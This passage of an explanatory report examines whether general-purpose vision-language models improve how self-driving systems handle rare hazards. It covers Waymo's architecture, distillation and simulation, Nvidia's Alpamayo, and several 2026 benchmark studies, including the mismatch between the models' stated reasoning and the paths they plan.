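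Responding to the ball in the road means inferring an unseen hazard from a visible clue. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 523 driving scenarios in which such a clue, or "precursor", appears before the hazard does. In one, a car ahead brakes for something hidden. They trained seven small models to describe the scene, identify the precursor, infer the hazard and recommend an action, using only frames from before the hazard came into view. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

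Training raised the models' scores for the recommended action from 0.27–0.60 to 0.77–0.83. Their scores for identifying the hazard rose much less, from 0.22–0.36 to 0.27–0.45, and with only about 78 test scenarios, that gain was within the margin of error for most of the models. They seem to have learned to slow down in suspicious scenes more than to work out what was wrong. They also still described many hazards that nothing in the scene supported. In the weak answers that Liu and colleagues examined, the most common mistake was attaching an action or position to the wrong road user.

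None of these tests included the strongest general-purpose models available in late 2026. Most of the tests used models small enough for researchers to download and run. Brusnicki and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it failed to give a usable answer in more than 90% of cases. Al Maruf and colleagues warn against assuming that larger models fail as often as the three they tested. The results are therefore better evidence about models that might be small enough to run in a car than about how much general knowledge could help.

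### Waymo's design

EMMA, a research model that Waymo described in 2024, was an early attempt to let a general-purpose model drive. It was based on Google's Gemini. It took camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a written record of the car's recent movement as input, and produced a series of points for the car to drive through.

In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke gives an example of what such a model can add. Shown a picture of an overturned car on streetcar tracks, a vision-language model recommended slowing down, keeping out of the emergency crews' way and perhaps taking another route. The same advice would have helped in Austin, where Waymo cars later blocked emergency crews. However, this is a single example on a slide, and the model only had to describe the scene.

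Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* (October 2024) describes combining the company's driving software with the "world knowledge" of vision-language models. Waymo called these its next generation of models but wrote that they were already improving its cars' abilities. Some cars in the IIHS crash study may therefore have benefited from general knowledge in the last months of 2024, so the study is slightly weaker evidence about narrow systems.

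In the design Waymo published in 2025, the language model no longer drives the car. Sensor data takes two routes. On the fast route, a network called the Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce a list of objects and a set of numbers that summarise the scene. On the slow route, a vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data, processes the camera images. Both routes lead to the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and proposes paths for the car. A validation layer then checks the chosen path.

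If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, for example, the fast route may detect no problem with driving past, while the vision-language model can recognise the fire and send the decoder a signal that favours turning round or going another way. Waymo gives no figures for how often this signal changes where a car goes, or how often it is right.

In August 2026, Waymo explained why it doesn't let a vision-language model control the car. In its experience, these models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. Recognising a fire is of little use if the model misjudges its distance by ten metres. Waymo therefore uses the model for hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash site.

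This arrangement works better for hazards that give the car time to wait for the slow model's answer. A burning vehicle or an officer directing traffic, for example, usually stays in view for several seconds. Remote staff can help with the same kinds of scene, but the slow model is always available and doesn't depend on a phone network. For a sudden hazard such as the ball, the general model's knowledge can help only if it was built into the fast part of the system before the trip started.

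### Teachers and students

Distillation can put broad world knowledge into a car's onboard model. Waymo's full models are too large to run in a car, so the company uses them as teachers for smaller student models. Engineers run the teacher on many scenes and train the student to reproduce its outputs.

A teacher model can provide more information than a recording. Suppose a company has 1,000 recordings of a ball rolling into the road, and a child follows in 20 of them. Each recording shows only whether a child followed. A good teacher could give the probability that a child will follow in each scene, such as 10% for a toy ball outside a playground and 0.1% for a golf ball beside a golf course. The student model can learn how the risk differs between scenes from far fewer examples.

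But the student learns only from the scenes its developers choose. If none of them includes a minibus with its wheelchair ramp down, the student may react to the minibus as it would to any parked vehicle, even if the teacher would have predicted someone on the ramp. It may also copy the teacher's mistakes. Waymo says that distillation keeps the superior performance of the large models, but it hasn't published a teacher's scores alongside its student's.

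The student model in the car has the same structure as the full model, according to Waymo, so it may contain a small language component. If that component still holds much general knowledge, the car is not a narrow system. If the student model has kept only a set of trained reactions, general knowledge helped to build the car but isn't stored in it.

### Simulating what the fleet has never met

General knowledge can also enter a driving system through its simulator. Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, which limits them to the kinds of situations its cars have encountered.

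Engineers can describe a scene in words, move the other road users, or send the car down a different path from the one recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. A car can practise in these scenes without danger.

The simulator helps only with situations that someone requests or that it happens to generate. The scenes also have to be accurate in ways that matter for driving. A video model could produce convincing floodwater but show cars starting to float at the wrong depth. A car trained on such scenes might turn back only when water looked deep, and so drive into dangerous water that looked shallow. Waymo's account of the World Model includes no measurements of this kind of accuracy.

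### Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia

According to Axios, Tesla and Wayve say their end-to-end networks are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo routes general knowledge through an identifiable component. In an end-to-end network, any general knowledge is spread through the same weights that steer the car, so engineers can't tell from the design alone whether the network has any.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, meaning vision-language models that developers have retrained to control a machine. They first write a short explanation of what the car should do, and then a second network, the "action expert", produces the path. An engineer can read the reasoning, for example that the car is going to stop for a pedestrian, but this is useful only if the car does what the explanation describes.

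### Explanations that don't match the action

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and four other models. It inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at the point the test car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any change in the planned path was a response to the object.

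Four of the six models hardly reacted when the researchers inserted a pedestrian two seconds ahead, and their share of safe plans rose by about two percentage points or less. Alpamayo 1.5 did much better. On scenes from Nvidia's own data, its share of safe plans rose by 36 points for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. The newer Alpamayo 2 gained only 16 points. There was enough room to stop, since a car at 25 mph travels about 22 metres in two seconds and needs about eight to brake hard to a stop on a dry surface.

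In the vast majority of scenes with an inserted pedestrian, Alpamayo's explanation mentioned the pedestrian and recommended slowing or stopping, but the path usually didn't slow enough to avoid a collision. Theodoridis and colleagues swapped explanations between scenes and found that the image affected the path more than the explanation did. Even after an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both versions still collided in most scenes.

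The explanations were also often wrong when the inserted car was stationary. One version described the car as stationary in only a third of cases and the other in only a quarter, perhaps because cars ahead are usually moving in the training data.

More practice at ordinary driving may even weaken the response to hazards. Over the stages of its training, another model, ReCogDrive, improved its score on a standard benchmark from 84.1 to 90.8, but its gain in safe plans for a stationary car two seconds ahead, measured at low speeds, fell from 10 points to 3. Ordinary recordings contain very little hard braking, so a model that gets better at imitating them may become less likely to brake hard.

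Theodoridis and colleagues reduced the problem with just 276 training steps. They retrained the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, using scenes with inserted hazards and artificial examples of braking, and left the vision-language model unchanged. The average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41 points. For animals, which did not appear in the new training, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28 points. In unedited images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%.

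They conclude that the endless variety of rare situations calls for only a few responses, such as emergency braking. Developers could therefore train the responses directly and rely on the general model to recognise the situations. This idea is promising and fits the results for animals. But ReCogDrive's vision-language model had also been trained on driving scenes, so the experiment doesn't show that its ability to recognise these situations came from non-driving data. An animal standing in the lane is also much easier to recognise as a hazard than a parked van with a child behind it.

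The test probably overestimates how often the cars would crash, because it scored only one plan per scene. A car on the road keeps updating its plan and might still brake in time.

### Delay

Liu and colleagues' data show how little time a slow model has. In a typical scenario, the hazard became visible about 1.6 seconds after the precursor, and the collision or near miss came 2.9 seconds after the precursor. Their two main models, running on a data-centre processor, took about 1.5 and 2.4 seconds to produce a full answer. The faster one would have finished about when the hazard became visible, and a quick system with no understanding of precursors could have started braking then too. The slower one would have finished half a second before the collision or near miss.

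Leaving out the reasoning doesn't save much time. The slower model still took two seconds when it output only an action. Faster processors, smaller models and distillation will shorten these times, but a smaller model may also contain less world knowledge.

### What general training adds

To measure the value of general knowledge, a developer would train two systems on the same driving data, with the same sensors and planner, but start only one of them from a general-purpose model. The developer would then compare how they handle rare situations. The test should be closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect what happens next. An open-loop test scores a plan against a recording, so it doesn't measure the plan's consequences. Each of the closest published experiments fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

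*DRIFT* (2026) compares two versions of a driving system that received the same driving training. Before that training, one version, the language version, spent two rounds learning to answer questions about road scenes with the help of a language model. In closed-loop simulation, the language version had a driving score of 95.94 and the other version 95.45, a modest difference given how much scores vary between runs. The language version had two collisions with pedestrians, compared with seven for the other. If the two versions were equally safe, a split of nine collisions at least this favourable to the language version would occur about 9% of the time. The questions were also about driving, so the improvement could have come from the extra driving data rather than from general knowledge.

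The scenarios weren't rare either. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, point out that closed-loop benchmarks usually test models on the kinds of scenario they trained on. They built 100 pairs of simulated routes, each with a familiar route and a copy that differs only in something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table shows scores for four of the models they tested. Each score combines driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully.

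| Model | Uses a language model | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| Orion | Yes | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| HiP-AD | No | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |

SimLingo's score fell more than those of the models without general knowledge, whereas it should have fallen less if general knowledge made driving robust. Orion's score fell the least, but it started much lower. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model, because the models also differ in their training and sensors. For example, SimLingo has one camera, while TransFuser++ also has lidar.

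SimLingo did especially badly when a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead, colliding with them in 87% of cases. Its written output often mentioned a car or cyclist that didn't exist. It had learned to describe and follow vehicles, and apparently kept doing so when none was there. If the original language model had general knowledge of pedestrians, that knowledge was no longer usable after the driving training.

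SimLingo did better than TransFuser++ when Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the layout of roadworks. SimLingo's score fell by about a quarter, from 75.7 to 56.1. TransFuser++ scored only 33.2 on the usual layout and zero when the main warning sign was missing. Both kinds of model failed when there was a wall across the road. Most of the walls had a picture of a road printed on them, and models that had driven the familiar routes almost perfectly scored zero. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, even though its lidar could detect the wall regardless of the picture.

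Other experiments keep the driving data fixed but use open-loop tests. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), training a planner to match the internal representations of a pretrained vision model raised its score from 83.6 to 89.0. Matching a network with random weights instead lowered it to 82.0, so the pretraining clearly mattered. But a vision model can learn a lot about shapes and distances without learning why a child follows a ball, and the benchmark is mostly ordinary driving.

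*ReDrive* (2026) compares three vision models that had different general pretraining but were trained on the same driving data. The model pretrained on video did better than the two pretrained on still images. Further training on driving video raised its score only from 88.9 to 89.2, so it had apparently already learned much of what this planner needed. All three models had some general pretraining, so the comparison doesn't include a narrow system.

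Results are mixed on whether general knowledge helps in rare driving scenes. Using a Waymo dataset of such scenes, Dong and Zhu (2026) found in *FROST-Drive* that their planner did better when they left the vision part of a vision-language model unchanged than when they retrained it on driving data, which suggests that retraining can damage useful general knowledge. Greer and colleagues used the same dataset and gave a planner summaries of each scene from CLIP and another general vision model. Its rating against human judgements fell from 7.34 to 6.79. They think the summaries conveyed what was in the scene but not where it was.

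Both results can be right, since a planner may benefit from detailed general vision but not from a single summary of the whole image. So far, how developers connect a general model to the planner seems to matter at least as much as whether they use one. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) tests ten families of vision-language-action models under one protocol, on the premise that it is still unclear which design choices make them accurate and robust.

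Two further comparisons make it hard to separate the effect of general knowledge from that of driving data. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) pairs the same planner with either a vision-language model or a vision-only model, but the vision-language model is first trained on extra driving images with text. *Poutine* (2025) removes either the written captions or a large set of driving videos from a model's training. Both versions scored lower than the full model on Waymo's long-tail scenes, with nearly identical scores (7.94 and 7.95). Both also started from a general vision-language model, so the result doesn't show how much that starting point helped.

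Researchers are building tests that cover both answering questions and driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) gives 15 vision-language models questions about road scenes and includes 100 closed-loop scenarios in which a model controls a simulated car. The scenarios cover common events such as merging and sudden braking, so they are a better test of whether a model can use its knowledge than of whether it can handle unusual events.

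Waymo's public accounts of its design give no figure for how much the Gemini-trained component improves safety, but the company has the data and simulator to run the full experiment. It could train a second version on the same driving logs without that component, then test both versions in a few hundred strange situations. If one version failed in 10% of them and the other in 5%, about 430 situations for each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The second version would also have to train without the World Model, because scenes from that simulator would reintroduce general knowledge. The test situations should come from real events that happened after training ended, because engineers making them up might choose only hazards they had already prepared the cars for.
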